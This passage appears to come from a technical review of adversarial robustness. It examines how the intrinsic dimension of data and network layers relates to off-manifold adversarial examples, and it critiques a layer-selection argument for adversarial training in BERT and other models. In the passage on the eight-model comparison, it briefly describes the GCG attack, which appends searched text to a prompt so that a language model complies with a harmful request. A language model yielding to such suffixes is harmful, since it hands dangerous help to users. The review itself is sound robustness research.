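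| On-manifold | √m / (c √(k(2 + τ²))) | (√m + τ √(log 2m)) / (c (2 + τ²)) |

If τ stays fixed, the off-manifold bounds fall as the gap d − m widens. But the assumptions require τ² to be at most of the order of m/d. At that limit, the Euclidean bound for off-manifold attacks levels off at about √m/(c√k), the same order as the on-manifold bound. The off-manifold bound goes to zero only under the ℓ∞ norm, because the same Euclidean length is spread over more and more coordinates. Under the theorem, an attacker limited by Euclidean norm therefore gains no lasting advantage by leaving the manifold.

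The theorem also requires the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular to each other, and because of its constants, even with just two clusters, all the assumptions can hold together only if m is more than a billion. Another limit is that the off-manifold attack moves along a combination of the clusters' shifts. If those shifts are large enough to rank among the data's main linear directions, the same attack would count as on-manifold under the projection error used by Altinisik and colleagues.

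Haldar and colleagues ran experiments at more realistic sizes. In one simulation, they fixed m at 100, increased d, and measured how strong an attack had to be to reduce accuracy to 10%. As d grew, weaker off-manifold attacks were enough, and a smaller proportion of each unrestricted attack lay on the manifold. In another, they fixed d at 2,000, and the networks became more robust as m increased. This second simulation is closer to a comparison of BERT's layers, which all have the same width. Smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly, as one would expect if training had produced the off-manifold weakness.

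Haldar and colleagues widened the gap in real images without adding information, by putting grey borders around MNIST digits. A three-pixel border raised d from 784 to 1,156 and left all distances between images unchanged. Networks trained on images with wider borders failed under smaller Euclidean perturbations, until the required size levelled off. The trend agrees with the theory, but the mechanism may differ because the networks were convolutional. Their convolutional layers apply the same weights across the whole image, so they have no separate weights for the border.

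They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. Between 64 × 64 and 320 × 320 pixels, d rose 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 28.9 to 31.3. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy after training, but those with higher resolution were more vulnerable to PGD. This test isolates the effect of d less well than the one with grey borders because it used the ℓ∞ norm. With the same ε per pixel value, an attacker can move five times as far in Euclidean distance on the largest images as on the smallest.

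### Covering the space around the data

Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works by closing the dimension gap, since the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold but perturbed copies of them extend in all d dimensions. They add that filling so many dimensions takes many more examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) had already calculated how much of the surrounding space such copies cover in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*.

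To resist every perturbation of length up to ε, a classifier must be correct within a distance ε of the whole manifold. If the manifold is a thread in a room, this region is a cable with the thread at its core. Adversarial training, however, searches only within balls of radius ε around the training examples, like beads on the thread. Beads that just touch each other cover the whole thread and two thirds of the cable. If the thread runs through a space of 100 dimensions, the same row of beads still covers the thread but fills only about an eighth of the cable. For n training examples on a manifold of m-dimensional volume V, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that the fraction covered is at most of the order of

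$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{d-m}\right)^{m/2}\frac{n\,\varepsilon^{m}}{V}$$

For any fixed number of examples, this goes to zero as the codimension d − m increases.

A low fraction is harmful only if the network makes mistakes outside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell modelled adversarial training as a procedure that guarantees correct answers inside the balls and nothing beyond them. They compared it with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training example. The region closest to an example, its Voronoi cell, stretches far out from the manifold when the examples are dense, so it covers much of the space that the balls miss. For two parallel flat sheets, one per class, the ball-based procedure needs at least 2^(m/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour classifier, or over a thousand times as many when m = 20. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi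 Constraints* (2019) proposed a modification of adversarial training based on the same geometric framework.

Real networks do extrapolate beyond the balls, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested them. They trained networks with PGD on two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, using ε = 1 and 450 examples, just enough for the balls to cover the planes. The test points lay midway between training examples. Attacks smaller than ε still succeeded, and smaller attacks were enough at higher codimension. Training on 6,498 examples helped, especially at low codimension, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with the original 450.

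A second experiment measured the direction of attacks on ordinarily trained networks. The data lay on two concentric circles, one per class, in spaces of increasing dimension. At a codimension of 10, 97% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the manifold, compared with about 41% expected for random vectors. At a codimension of 500, 93% were, but so would nearly all random vectors. As in the experiments of Shamir and colleagues, the number of off-manifold directions is enough to explain the result when the codimension is high. At a codimension of 1, 88% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular. The only perpendicular direction there runs straight towards or away from the other circle, so a perfectly off-manifold attack is also the shortest route to the other class.

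The covering argument suggests another reason why adversarial training might work less well where the intrinsic dimension is high. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated a lower bound on the number of balls of radius 1 needed to cover everything within a distance of 1 of a flat manifold. For d = 768, the bound is about 120 examples per unit of area if m = 2, but more than 10²⁰ per unit of volume if m = 20. If the data in the first layer of encoders such as BERT has a high intrinsic dimension, adversarial training there might give little robustness because the examples cover so little of the space, whatever proportion of them is off-manifold.

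## Does high dimension not make adversarial examples easier to find?

As described above, data of low intrinsic dimension leave an attacker many directions off the manifold. Other researchers, including Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues in *High intrinsic dimensionality facilitates adversarial attack* (2021), have concluded that high dimension makes classifiers vulnerable. Both claims can be true because they concern different kinds of perturbation. In some papers, "dimension" doesn't refer to the data at all.

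### Moving an input towards another data point

This line of work began with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, considered an attacker who picks a training example from another class and moves the input straight towards it. At some point, that example becomes the input's nearest neighbour and the predicted label changes.

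How far an attacker must move an input to change its nearest neighbour depends on how much farther away the other examples are. If the data are spread evenly in m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^m. The 100th nearest neighbour is then about 100^(1/m) times as far away as the nearest, which is 10 times as far in 2 dimensions, 1.26 times in 20 and 1.01 times in 400. In high dimension the neighbours are almost equally far away, so a small move can change which one is closest.

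For data that do not spread evenly, Amsaleg and colleagues replaced m with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the measure that Ma and colleagues later used to look for adversarial examples. Suppose the target is the input's k-th nearest neighbour, and the attacker moves the input a fraction δ of the way towards it. The theorem guarantees that the target becomes the nearest neighbour if δ exceeds, by any margin however small,

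$$1-(2k)^{-2/\text{LID}}$$

For k = 100, the threshold is 41% of the way at an LID of 20 and 2.6% at an LID of 400.

The guarantee requires Euclidean distances, LID that varies continuously around the input, δ below one half, and a large enough dataset. The required size increases with LID. Even then, the target becomes the nearest neighbour only in expectation, meaning that, on average, at most one data point lies as close to the perturbed input as the target does.

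Amsaleg and colleagues tested the trend on normally distributed data with 2 to 1,000 dimensions and up to a billion points. The necessary fraction fell as the dimension or the number of points rose. Above about 100 dimensions, the fraction was larger than the theoretical threshold, because even these datasets were too small for the theorem to apply. On a billion image descriptors of low to moderate LID, only 22 of 10,000 inputs had to move farther than the threshold. For features that deep networks extracted from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, many inputs did, but the necessary fraction still fell as LID rose.

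The 2021 paper extended the theory to search systems, which return the stored items most similar to a query, and covered moves both towards and away from a target. One of its theorems gives the fraction of the distance needed to raise an item from rank k to rank j as 1 − (j/k)^(1/LID). Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, showed that exceeding this threshold does not guarantee success, contrary to the theorem, and derived the probability of success. At an LID of 20, the threshold for bringing the 100th item to first place is 21% of the distance. By Furon's formula, a move of that length succeeds only 37% of the time, and a 90% success rate requires 29% of the distance. At an LID of 400, the threshold is 1.1% and a 90% success rate requires 1.7%, so the required move still shrinks as dimension rises under Furon's formula.

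All these lengths are fractions of the distance to the target, while a perturbation budget is an absolute length. For a fixed number of normally distributed points with the same variance in each of m dimensions, the distance between points grows like √m, but the difference between the distances to the nearest and the 100th nearest neighbour levels off. The necessary fraction then shrinks because the target is farther away, so an attacker with a fixed budget ε gains nothing.

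This difference may help explain an apparent conflict with Haldar and colleagues, whose simulated networks became more robust as m rose. In their model, the cluster centres lie √m from the origin, so the classes move apart as m increases.

When choosing which layer to perturb, the direction of the perturbation matters more than its length. On a flat manifold, a straight line between two data points stays on the manifold, so the theory describes on-manifold perturbations there and does not estimate how often attacks leave the manifold. Amsaleg and colleagues acknowledge that its extension to deep networks is a conjecture.

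### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied neural networks on data whose intrinsic dimension m is close to the dimension d of the surrounding space, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). The two classes lay on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A sphere has one dimension fewer than the space around it, so m = 499, the codimension is 1 and m/d is 99.8%.

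A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD then searched for errors, rescaling the point to its original radius after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The errors were too rare for random testing to find, but they were close to almost every data point.

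Gilmer and colleagues proved that, on such a sphere, a low error rate cannot keep errors far away. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors farthest from the other points on average is a single cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area covers only heights above 0.98. In 500 dimensions, the coordinates of a random point are typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, and the cap has to start at a height of about 0.10 to contain 1% of them. In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

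$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where p is the accuracy on the inner sphere and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate has to fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three different designs, and all came close to this limit. But a network can avoid errors even in high dimension. One design, which can represent only ellipsoidal boundaries, learned one that separated the spheres perfectly when given unlimited training data. With a million training examples, it got the boundary wrong along most of the 500 axes but made no errors on 20 million random points, because the mistakes along different axes nearly always cancelled out. The search found no errors in the original network when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions.

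With a codimension of 1, staying on the manifold only slightly increases the distance an attacker must move. If the boundary is midway between the spheres, the shortest off-manifold step across it from the inner sphere is 0.15, compared with 0.18 to an error along the sphere. For the image classifiers that Shamir and colleagues attacked, staying on the estimated manifold multiplied the distance by four to six.

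The limit may not explain errors on real images well. The sphere's data vary equally in all directions, while MNIST digits vary mostly along a few. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST but was on average 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So geometry alone does not prevent an MNIST classifier from being much more robust than this one.

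Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, found a similar effect of dimension in linear classifiers. They counted only perturbations perpendicular to the true classifier's weights, which leave the probability of each true label unchanged. Suppose the data are normally distributed over all d dimensions, inputs have a length of about 1, and the learned and true weights have a correlation of 0.9. By their formula, a perturbation of length 0.1 can reverse the prediction for 34% of inputs at d = 100 and 77% at d = 768. The proportion approaches 100% as d grows, unless the weights match exactly. Since the data fill the space, none of these perturbations is off-manifold.

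### More pixels, same picture

Some theories of vulnerability concern the ambient dimension d instead. Shafahi and colleagues, for example, assume that each class is spread over the whole cube of possible pixel values, with a limit on its density at any point. They prove that when d is large, almost every point is either misclassified or close to an adversarial example.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) checked this assumption by shrinking the same photographs to a range of resolutions. As resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the cube, which violates the assumption. Adversarial examples still became easier to make, needing less distortion for the same success rate. The paper leaves open whether geometry or network architecture is the cause. *It Is All About Data*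 (2023), a survey, describes a study in which penalising steep gradients weakened the effect of input dimension, so at least part of that effect depends on training.

Adding pixels to the same picture, as in the ImageNet test by Haldar and colleagues, raises the ambient dimension d but barely changes the intrinsic dimension m, so the normalised intrinsic dimension m/d falls. Greater vulnerability at high resolution is consistent with the argument that a low m/d makes off-manifold attacks easier.

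### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but they mean the dimension of a set that the network defines. They call it the network's perceptual manifold for a class c:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^d:\ p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

A network's manifold for class c is the set of all possible images that the network assigns to c with more than 90% confidence. If the network confidently labels a patch of static "cat", the static belongs to its cat manifold. The data manifold of cats contains only images that look like cats and does not depend on the network.

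Salvatore and colleagues sampled this set by adjusting random noise, and measured the dimension of the samples mainly by the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their main linear directions. If all d variances are equal, the ratio is d. If only one is nonzero, the ratio is 1. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2. As a check, Salvatore and colleagues also used the estimator based on each point's two nearest neighbours. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it gave at least 500 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of one class.

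More robust networks had lower participation ratios. A network with 43% robust accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel had ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class. The ratio averaged about 250 for the most robust networks, still far above the ratio for natural images.

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link with a simple model in which the perceptual manifold is a flat ellipsoid with q dimensions. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid has a perpendicular part, which averages (d − q)/6, and a remainder that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For d = 3,072, the perpendicular part averages 509 if q = 20 but only 2 if q = 3,060. Searches from noise in the real networks also ended closer to their starting points when the perceptual manifold had more dimensions.

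This evidence is a correlation, and the sampling method may account for part of it. Robust networks are often only 60–70% confident about photographs they classify correctly. A 90% threshold therefore selects a narrower part of a robust network's class region than of an ordinary network's, which could lower the measured dimension. The noisy starting points may also matter, because a search that has to move only slightly keeps most of the noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions.

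CLIP is a model that scores how well images match a text. Its perceptual manifold had about as many dimensions when the text was a meaningless string of letters as when it was "a photo of a bedroom", which shows that the manifold depends little on real images. The comparison of CIFAR-10 networks used the same data for every network, so m and d did not vary. It therefore provides no evidence about what happens when the data have a higher intrinsic dimension.

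### Three meanings of "harder"

If adversarial examples are "harder" to find, this can mean that fewer perturbations end off the manifold, that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to cause an error, or that the search takes more computation. The results so far concern the first two meanings:

| Result | What increases | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting directions | The data's m, at fixed d | Fewer perturbations end off-manifold |
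| Leftover weights in a linear classifier | The data's m, at fixed d | An off-manifold attack must be longer |
| Amsaleg and colleagues | The data's local m | A shorter move, relative to the distance between neighbours, changes the nearest neighbour |
| Gilmer and colleagues | The data's m, with d = m + 1 | On-manifold errors lie closer, at the same error rate |
| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | d, for the same pictures | Less distortion causes an error |
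| Salvatore and colleagues | The dimension of the region assigned to a class | The region comes closer to any image |

A high intrinsic dimension can make off-manifold examples rare and, at the same time, on-manifold errors easy to reach. On the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, a random perturbation of length 0.18 ends only about 0.016 from the sphere, mostly because the sphere curves away beneath it. With a tolerance of 0.05, almost no random perturbation of this length would count as off-manifold. Yet a typical point has a misclassified point on the sphere within about the same distance.

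The work on nearest neighbours and spheres does not contradict the first premise of Altinisik and colleagues, which concerns only how often adversarial examples are off-manifold. But that work does raise a doubt about their advice. If small on-manifold moves in a layer of high intrinsic dimension cause errors, that layer may be vulnerable, and adversarial training that perturbs only a later layer never exposes the network to those moves. How much this matters depends on whether real attacks, such as replacing words, produce such moves.

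The computation needed to perturb a layer depends mainly on how many layers the gradient has to pass through, not on the dimension of the data. In BERT, for a given number of PGD steps, perturbing a layer whose data have 20 dimensions takes as much computation as perturbing one at the same depth whose data have 400. SMAAT needs less computation for encoders because of where the selected layer is, not because the data there have fewer dimensions.

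Higher dimension can indirectly increase the computation needed, if a search takes more steps to find a damaging perturbation or if training takes more examples to cover the space around the data. Finding the nearest error exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Gilmer and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps for their estimates, while adversarial training usually takes only a few steps and uses whatever perturbation they produce.

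## How does intrinsic dimension change from layer to layer?

Altinisik and colleagues compared the layers of eight models to support their first premise. For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the data and measured how far adversarial examples lay from the data manifold. They used a different method for each measurement, and the two methods can imply different manifolds.

### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

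Facco and colleagues introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN, in 2017. It uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from each data point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is often much farther away than the first in low dimension, but the two distances are nearly equal in high dimension.

Suppose that the data around a point spread evenly in I dimensions, at least as far as the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio exceeds μ if this neighbour lies in the smaller ball of radius r₂/μ, which has a fraction μ^(−I) of the larger ball's volume. The probability of a ratio above μ is therefore μ^(−I), and differentiating gives the density of the ratios:

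$$f(\mu\mid I)=I\,\mu^{-(I+1)}$$

For N points, the best estimate is the I that makes the observed ratios most likely. The logarithm of their joint density is N ln I − (I + 1)(ln μ₁ + … + ln μ_N). It is greatest where its derivative with respect to I is zero, which gives

$$\hat I=\frac{N}{\ln\mu_1+\ln\mu_2+\dots+\ln\mu_N}$$

For example, the ratios 1.02, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20 have logarithms of 0.020, 0.049, 0.095 and 0.182, which add up to 0.346, so the estimate is 4/0.346, or 11.6. Four points are far too few in practice. If the ratios are independent, the random error is about I/√N, which is half the estimate with four points and 1% of it with 10,000.

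TwoNN can handle a curved manifold because it needs the data to be evenly spread only as far as the second neighbour. The overall scale of a layer's representations does not matter, because multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged. But the ratios become hard to tell apart as dimension rises. Half of them are below 1.072 in 10 dimensions, below 1.023 in 30 and below 1.002 in 400. Salvatore and colleagues warn that TwoNN gives too low a value in high dimension.

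### The usual profile is a rise and then a fall

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied this kind of estimate to the layers of trained image classifiers. The dimension rose in the early layers and then fell steadily towards the output, a profile often called a "hunchback". In every layer, the dimension was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units. Networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately.

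The profile seems to come from learning something general about the images. It did not appear in untrained networks, or in networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise their examples. Principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions along which data vary most, did not reveal the profile. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that trained networks place the data on low-dimensional manifolds that are not necessarily flat.

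The late fall can show up in a linear measure, however. *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2016) used principal components to estimate the dimension of object images in three successive late layers of the image network VGG. The estimates were 159, 62 and 50, which are fairly high for late layers, as linear estimates of curved data tend to be.

Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and LLaMA, often have a similar profile. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) examined models trained on protein sequences and on images, and found that the data manifold expanded in the first layers and then contracted. These models learn by predicting parts of their own input, so their last layers have to recover its details. The middle layers are therefore likely to best capture what an input means, whereas a classifier needs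 that information at the end.

In *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in the image transformers DINOv2 and CLIP. They applied the two-neighbour ratio to the class token, the counterpart of BERT's summary marker. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), almost all earlier studies found that intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, in text models as well as image models.

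### A rising estimate does not always mean more dimensions

The early rise is surprising because a layer that computes its output only from the previous layer's output cannot add dimensions. If m numbers are enough to locate an input on the data manifold, the same m numbers determine its representation in every later layer. The layer can still bend or stretch the manifold, or flatten it to fewer dimensions.

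Stretching alone can change the estimate. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) gives the example of a manifold whose measured dimension becomes one when one coordinate is multiplied by a large factor. Suppose 1,000 points lie in a square with side length 1, and we stretch one side to 10,000. Neighbouring points are now about 10 apart along the strip, which is still only 1 wide, so TwoNN gives an estimate of about 1. If a later layer shrinks the long side again, the estimate rises to about 2, although the layer has added no information.

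Brightness could be such a coordinate in photographs. If it varies much more than anything else, it dominates the distances between images and hides other variation until the network reduces the differences in brightness. *Prune and distill* (2022), a study of the rat brain, recounts a conjecture by Ansuini and colleagues that the early rise happens because networks discard low-level information such as brightness and contrast. The study applied TwoNN to the responses of neurons in four successive visual areas and found a similar profile, in which the dimension rose up to the third area and fell in the fourth.

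The profile also depends on the data. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* used artificial data built from a hierarchy of features and found that the dimension fell from layer to layer in convolutional networks, without rising first.

In a transformer, the intrinsic dimension of a single token can genuinely rise from layer to layer. The class token starts with the same value for every image, so its intrinsic dimension is zero before the first layer. Each layer then adds information from the rest of the image, and the token's dimension can rise until it matches that of the images themselves. In a generative language model, the last token's starting value depends on which word or fragment it is and on its position, and the layers add information from the earlier text in the same way.

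Intrinsic dimension can also vary between classes within a layer. Scheidt and Hansen (2023), in *Universality of Intrinsic Dimension of Latent Representations Across Models*, compared three image transformers on the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that the dimension varied between classes in much the same way in all three. An image from a low-dimensional class may therefore have more off-manifold directions to attack than the layer's overall dimension suggests.

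### Measuring distance with linear directions

TwoNN gives a dimension but no map of the manifold, so it can't tell whether a particular example has left it. For this, Altinisik and colleagues used the projection error. They rescaled each layer's representations to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then computed the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the data vary most. If the columns of U_k are the first k of these eigenvectors and z is a rescaled representation, the projection error is the length of

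$$e_k(z)=z-U_kU_k^{\top}z$$

In a three-dimensional example, we keep only the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The point (3, 4, 1) projects to (3, 4, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 1), which has length 1. A perturbation then moves the point to (3.5, 3.5, 1.5), which projects to (2.94, 3.92, 0). The error is now (0.56, −0.42, 1.5), with a length of about 1.66. With an error tolerance of 1.2, the original point counts as on-manifold and the perturbed one as off-manifold.

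The paper uses the tolerance γ in two rules. The number of directions to keep, k, is the smallest number for which the errors of all the training examples add up to no more than γ. An adversarial example is off-manifold if its own error is larger than γ. Taken literally, these rules are inconsistent, because the first compares γ with a total and the second compares it with a single error. For the 120,000 articles of AG News, an adversarial article could lie 100,000 times as far from the flat space as the average training article and still count as on-manifold. The rules make more sense if γ limits the average training error rather than the total.

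The 2024 version gives no numerical value for γ. To compare layers, it plots the average projection error of adversarial examples as a proxy for the proportion that are off-manifold. A few examples with very large errors could raise this average without changing the proportion much.

### The comparison of eight models

For both measurements, Altinisik and colleagues learned the manifold from training data. They made the adversarial examples from separate test data or, for the decoders, from a set of harmful prompts. They attacked the image models with PGD and the encoders with TextFooler, which replaces words with close neighbours in a table of word meanings. For the decoders they used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for text that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the prompt.

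| Models | Data used to learn the manifold | Representation measured | m/d with increasing depth | Where projection error is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa (encoders) | AG News, IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews | Class marker | Falls | Last layers |
| ViT, DeiT (image transformers) | CIFAR-10 | Class token | Rises | An early layer, but not the first |
| VGG-13 (convolutional network) | CIFAR-10 | Layer output | Rises | First layer |
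| LLaMA-2-7b, Vicuna (decoders) | HelpSteer, a set of prompts with rated answers | Last token | Rises | An early layer, but not the first |
| Mistral-7b (decoder) | HelpSteer | Last token | Rises | First layer |

In the encoders, the average projection error rose steadily with depth as the normalised intrinsic dimension, m/d, fell. In the other models, the error was generally lower in late layers, where m/d was higher. Altinisik and colleagues call the correlation between the two measures strong, with very few exceptions, but they show the values only as curves and give no correlation coefficient. The published version's abstract can mislead because it describes low dimension in an encoder's later layers as "favoring on-manifold AEs" (adversarial examples). This is consistent with the rest of the argument only if it refers to ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the first layer,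 where the dimension is high.

The four models whose error is highest just after the first layer are exceptions to the expected pattern. Altinisik and colleagues explain this by noting that a transformer's class token or last token starts with a fixed value, so an attack on the rest of the input takes a few layers to affect it. In VGG-13, which has no such token, every layer's output depends directly on the image, and the error peaks immediately.

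This explanation creates a problem for the encoder results, because BERT's class marker also starts with the same value for every text, and an attack on the words can change it only through the layers above. The marker's projection error could therefore rise with depth even if the intrinsic dimension stayed the same. TextFooler strengthens this effect because it searches for word changes that alter the final prediction. The classifier computes that prediction from the marker's last representation, so a successful attack has to change the last representation but need not change the earlier ones much.

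### Disagreements with the usual profile

The steady fall in the encoders and the rise in the other models both differ from the usual hunchback shape, a rise followed by a fall. For image models, Altinisik and colleagues reconcile their findings with those of Ansuini and colleagues by pointing out that convolutional networks narrow towards the output, so m/d can rise while m falls.

This is plausible for VGG-13. On images of 32 × 32 pixels, its first layer outputs 65,536 numbers and its last convolutional layer 2,048. If m fell from 20 to 10 between them, m/d would still rise 16-fold, from 0.03% to 0.49%. (These values of m are illustrative.)

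But ViT and DeiT have the same width at every layer, so m/d rises and falls with m. If m rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones, as Huang and colleagues found for DINOv2 and CLIP, the layer with the lowest dimension could be near either end. The difference may come from the models or the images, since ViT and DeiT classified CIFAR-10 photographs while DINOv2 and CLIP learned general-purpose features. The narrowing of convolutional networks cannot explain it.

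Fine-tuning may explain much of the fall in the encoders. The BERT and RoBERTa models had already learned to sort news into four topics or reviews into positive and negative, and a classifier's last layer needs to retain little information about a text beyond its class. A general-purpose encoder might not show the same fall. Ansuini and colleagues also caution that how dimension changes during training is not fully understood and may depend on the architecture, dataset and training procedure.

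### The change in dimension may be too small

We can estimate how much a change in intrinsic dimension should matter from the formula 1 − m/d, the off-manifold share of a random perturbation. Suppose, for illustration, that m falls from 30 in BERT's first layer to 10 in its last, while d remains 768. The off-manifold share then rises from 96.1% to 98.7%, and a random perturbation of length 1 ends about 0.980 from the manifold in the first layer and 0.993 in the last. Lower dimension makes perturbations more off-manifold, as the premise predicts, but the difference is tiny. Most perturbations would count as on the manifold in the first layer and off it in the last only if the tolerance fell between those two distances.

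The same problem arises for the image models. In the VGG-13 example, the 16-fold rise in m/d lowers the off-manifold share only from 99.97% to 99.51%. Ansuini and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension is orders of magnitude smaller than the width in every layer of a trained network. If so, random perturbations are almost entirely off-manifold in every layer, and the off-manifold share can vary only slightly between layers.

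Real attacks, which follow the gradient, could differ far more between layers than random perturbations do. If so, the main reason would be what the network has learned to respond to in each layer, which m/d does not measure.

The explanation could still hold if the true dimension of the first layer were much higher than 30. For the off-manifold share to rise from one half to 98.7%, the intrinsic dimension m would have to fall from 384 to 10. TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, so a moderate estimate does not rule out such a fall. But the estimates would then provide no evidence for the fall, and the choice of layer would rest on numbers known to be wrong for the layers that matter most.

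### Two measures of one manifold

The linear approximation could also produce the trends. Projection error depends on k, the number of linear directions kept, rather than on the intrinsic dimension. On average, a share of 1 − k/d of a random perturbation lies outside the flat space. If, for illustration, k fell from 400 in the first layer to 50 in the last, that share would rise from 47.9% to 93.5%. Projection error could therefore increase greatly while the intrinsic dimension changed only slightly.

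One dimension can change without the other. A thread that twists through 100 directions has k = 100 but m = 1, and a layer that straightens it lowers k without changing m. Ansuini and colleagues found that linear methods miss the rise and fall of intrinsic dimension, which shows that the two dimensions can also change differently in real networks. Finding out which dimension accounts for the projection errors would require comparing both with the errors at each layer.

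The measures also differ in how they apply to the space between classes. Suppose a sentiment classifier's last layer places positive reviews in one tight cluster and negative reviews in another. A review's nearest neighbours are nearly always in its own cluster, so TwoNN measures variation within the clusters. The leading eigenvector runs from one cluster to the other, so a point halfway between them has almost no projection error, even though no real review has a representation there. An attack that pushes a review straight towards the opposite class is therefore on-manifold by the linear measure.

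### Examples made at the input

The attacks in these experiments changed the words, pixels or prompt. Altinisik and colleagues then ran the altered input through the network and measured its representation in each layer. The results show in which layers an attack on the input appears off-manifold. During training, SMAAT instead adds a perturbation directly to a layer's representation, and the experiments did not measure perturbations of that kind.

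Attacks on the input text and PGD in the last layer can behave differently. An altered text still passes through the earlier layers, so its representation in the last layer is one that some text can produce. PGD in that layer can move the representation to any point within the perturbation budget, including points that no text produces. An attack on the input might therefore stay close to the manifold in a layer where PGD easily leaves it.

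Comparing an attack's off-manifold distance across layers also mixes the direction of the movement with its length. Suppose a change of words moves the class marker by 0.5 in an early layer where m = 30, and by 2 in a late layer where m = 10, measured on the rescaled representations. If the direction of the movement is random, the distances from a flat manifold are about 0.49 and 1.99. This fourfold increase comes almost entirely from the greater length of the movement. Dividing the off-manifold distance by the total movement, much as Shamir and colleagues did with pixels, would separate direction from length.

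The token measured also differs from what ordinary adversarial training perturbs. For an image transformer, this training perturbs the pixels, but the measurements are of the class token. That token's low dimension in early layers may only mean that it contains little information about the image so far. The estimates by Pope and colleagues are better evidence that m/d is low for pixels. For text encoders, adversarial training at the first layer usually perturbs the vectors for all the words, but the reported dimension is that of the class token alone.

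Another weakness of the decoder results is that Altinisik and colleagues learned the manifold from HelpSteer but made the adversarial examples from harmful prompts. A harmful prompt may lie far from HelpSteer's main directions even before it is attacked, because it is about something else. If the attack string comes at the end of the prompt, the last token is part of that string and may be one that ordinary text rarely ends with. Both effects could raise the projection error in early layers even if the intrinsic dimension there were not low. Measuring the error on the same prompts without the attack string would show how much of it the subject matter causes.

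A direct test of the premise would run PGD separately in each layer, with a budget proportional to the typical distance between data points there. It would compare the off-manifold part of each perturbation with that of a random perturbation of equal length, and with the scatter of unaltered test data. Even if the results closely matched m/d, the cause would remain uncertain, because many properties of a network change steadily with depth and so correlate with one another. Stronger evidence would come from changing the dimension of the data while keeping the layer and its width fixed, as Haldar and colleagues did in their simulations.

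## Do off-manifold examples teach robustness and on-manifold examples accuracy?

Altinisik and colleagues' second premise is that training on off-manifold examples improves robustness and training on on-manifold examples improves clean accuracy. They treat it as established and cite four papers for it. In one of these, Ma and colleagues trained a detector of adversarial examples, not a classifier that resists them. Other researchers have compared the two kinds of training directly, though only on images and only by perturbing the input. Their results support the premise under some conditions and contradict it under others.

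### A dataset with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided the problem of the unknown manifold by making their own dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They drew each letter in each font 112 times with a random shift, shear, scale and rotation, which gave 1.12 million images of 28 × 28 pixels. For a given letter and font, six numbers determine the image, so the data lie on six-dimensional sheets in 784-dimensional space.

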